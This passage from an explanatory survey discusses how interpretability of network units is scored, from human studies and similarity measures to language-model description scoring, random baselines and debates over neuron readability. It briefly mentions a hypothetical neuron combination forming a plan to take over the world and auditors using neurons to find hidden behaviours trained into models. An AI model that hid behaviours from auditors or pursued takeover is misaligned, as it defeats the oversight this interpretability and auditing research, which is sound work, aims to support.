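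Across single units, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is an average of about 30 answers and contains some chance variation. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

Before collecting any new answers, they used the program's scores to predict how people would do on untested units. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The scores averaged 0.99 for the first group and about 0.6 for the second. When 236 new participants judged these units, their results were close to the predictions, with a correlation of 0.85 across units. Choosing only the extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this doesn't show that the program can rank moderately difficult units. But it did find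 units that people struggled with, which few of the computed measures in earlier sections have been shown to do.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 image networks, more networks than any user study could have covered. They found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units.

The program has the same limits as the test it replaces. It scores a unit on extreme images, so a high score doesn't mean that people understand the unit's ordinary activity. The score also depends on how the unit is shown, and can differ between photographs and synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that developers will train networks to score well, but this would create the risk described by Goodhart's law: training might produce units that respond to colours or textures that DreamSim can match easily, whether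 or not those units help anyone understand the network's decisions.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) also use similarity, but they measure several properties separately instead of combining them in one score. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, usually 30, and crop each to the part that matters for the activation. A large pretrained image-text model such as CLIP then turns each cropped image into a vector, and images with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Dreyer and colleagues use these vectors to measure clarity (whether the examples have a clear common meaning), polysemanticity (whether they have several meanings) and redundancy (whether other units have the same meaning).

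For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, the cat images would probably form one tight cluster and the car images another, with a large gap between them. The neuron would then score low on clarity and high on polysemanticity. But if the cats and cars share an outline, a model that compares images mainly by the objects in them could fail to detect it. Dreyer and colleagues also ran a user study on their measures, but agreement with users can't rule out this mistake, because users may miss the outline too.

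### Descriptions written by a language model

Units in language models respond to text, so a language model can describe them in words. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the usual way of scoring these descriptions to a system that OpenAI built in 2023. It works like this:

1. A program collects passages in which the unit is active and marks how active it is on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
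2. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of the Titanic".
3. A language model that sees only the description and some new text predicts the unit's activity on each token.
4. The unit's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The third step is a simulation task in which a language model stands in for the user. For example, a unit's real activity on the five words of "Their Titanic film showed steamships" might be 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2, while the language model, working from the unit's description, predicts 0, 9, 1, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.95, but it falls to −0.33 without the word "Titanic", because the model predicted some activity on "film" and none on "steamships". A high score can therefore come from a few strong activations even when the description is wrong about the weaker ones, as also happened with people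 and images.

Predicting a unit's activity on every token takes many queries to a language model. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a run on 400 neurons took 4,399 requests with about 64 questions each, or some 700 questions per neuron. In one version, the language model rates each token from 0, "nothing to do with the description", to 9, the strongest possible instance. The paper is about structural shortcuts in the test data, which could let a scorer do well without using the description. For example, if a unit is active mostly on the first word of each sentence, a scorer that always predicts high activity there will do well even if the description is about something else.

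A cheaper method, detection scoring, tests only whether the unit is active somewhere in a passage. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the research group EleutherAI used this method and open-source models to cut the cost by a factor of about 150. But detection can give a vague description a high score. If the unit responds only to the Titanic, the description "text about ships" is too broad, but it will still separate passages about the Titanic from random passages about cooking or football.

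Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how useful a description is. Suppose a unit is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge finds 95 of the 100 active ones but also wrongly picks 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picks activate the unit.

Some researchers skip prediction and have a language model rate the units. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o read the passages that activated a feature most strongly, described the feature and scored it according to a rubric. Human annotators checked its work. The average score for each method covered 100 features, all drawn from those that had passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. A method could therefore get a high average even if most of its features had failed the filters.

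### When a random network also scores well

A unit can be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. In 2025, researchers compared sparse autoencoders for trained language models with ones for networks whose weights were still random. They found that the usual average scores often weren't enough to tell whether an autoencoder had found features that came from learned computation.

One proposed explanation is that the structure is already in the text. The word "Titanic" enters the network as a distinctive pattern of numbers, and random weights scramble this pattern without erasing it, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that responds only to "Titanic". A language model can describe that feature perfectly, even though the feature shows nothing about what training did.

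The scores can still be useful. The researchers accepted that some features in trained networks clearly come from learned computation, and recommended comparing every result with a suitable random baseline. A feature for one word is also easy to understand, so a high score for it is arguably correct. But the score is not evidence that the feature explains what the network has learned.

Researchers can find that out by changing the unit and seeing what happens to the output. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) did this with a small image network that sorts pictures into ten classes. They looked up the eight channels most closely associated with a class, such as "dog", and made them more active. The network switched its answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random channels. Switching off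 a class's channels lowered accuracy on pictures of that class by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random channels. These results support the labels much better than a description score could, but they don't measure whether a person would understand the labels.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire challenged the belief that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, a belief he had helped to establish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), he argues that researchers misread the original examples. He now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

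The neuron didn't change between the two interpretations, so its readability depended partly on the person looking at it. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that fired mostly on the letters "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" again. A crowd worker who couldn't do that would reasonably judge the neuron polysemantic.

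The V shape may also help explain why people did so much worse with less extreme images. Someone who sees nine examples of cats and cars can match another cat to them without noticing the shape, but would find a pool table hard to place. Nobody has shown that this happened in the experiments.

The numbers for neurons have risen sharply since 2023, but they measure different things. Cammarata's recent figures are estimates that he and his colleagues made with AI tools. For Qwen3-32B, he counts "poles", treating a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which a judge model then used to predict activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron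 fire and what it adds to the model's output.

| Measurement | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, on GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026, on GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026, on Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Correct predictions of whether a neuron fires, compared with random text | 95% |
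| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

The first two rows best show how much the results depend on the method and the standard, because GPT-2 XL's neurons were the same in both years while the tools and the definition of success changed. Mowshowitz likewise warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Another low figure from 2023 came from a rater who scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which according to Cammarata meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

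Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main role and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main role in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the role for positive activity may differ from the role for negative activity.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. One neuron in the essay first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this one job with an offshoot, but another reader could count two jobs. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices and on how much weak activity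 one includes, and he advises against relying on the exact number. In an independent test, people who haven't seen his explanations could examine the neurons and try to predict their activity on ordinary inputs.

Cammarata's account of progress also seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, but their methods differed. Cammarata retrained GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He judged that one layer himself, drawing on long experience of such networks. Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks that differed in many ways, sampled units from many layers, and tested members of the public.

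Shone and Dunlap's method can disagree with the usual description scores even about a single neuron. One neuron they studied is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because these inputs are unrelated, but its output is easy to understand because it adds the word "John" to the model's answer in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

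Tigges and colleagues also measured how neuron activity affects the model's predictions. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations during each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. This test is harder than distinguishing active passages from random ones, because the predictions have to reproduce the activity that the model uses.

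They conclude that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. This partly answers the worry that people understand only extreme activity, since the rest may matter less. But people in Zimmermann and colleagues' study already struggled at the 99th percentile, which is within the top 3%. That study used image networks, which may differ from language models, so the comparison only suggests that it would be worth running a similar test with people on language-model neurons. An average error can also hide damage to rare abilities, which might be the ones an auditor cares about.

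### Why readable units are not enough

Suppose a small network decides on loans and has four perfectly readable units, for a steady job (A), no missed payments (B), owning a home (C) and low debts (D). An auditor who understands all four units still can't tell which policy the network follows without knowing how it combines them. One possible policy approves applicants with (A and B) or (C and D), and another approves those with (A and D) or (B and C). The two policies give different decisions for four of the 16 possible applicants. For example, only the first approves someone with a steady job and no missed payments who rents and has high debts.

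Nanda similarly suggests that in a large model, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the number of combinations is a real problem. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, and a single answer can depend on many neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

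At ten words per neuron, describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take about three million words, without covering how the neurons interact. As with the bank's 2,047-leaf tree, each line might be clear, but nobody could keep the whole in mind. Even if only 3% of the neurons remained unexplained, that would be more than 9,000 neurons, and an auditor couldn't assume they were harmless.

Partial understanding can still be useful for particular tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected for their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. A researcher can compare how many hidden behaviours auditors find with and without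 the neuron descriptions. This is closer to a test with the bank's own auditors than any score for a single unit is.
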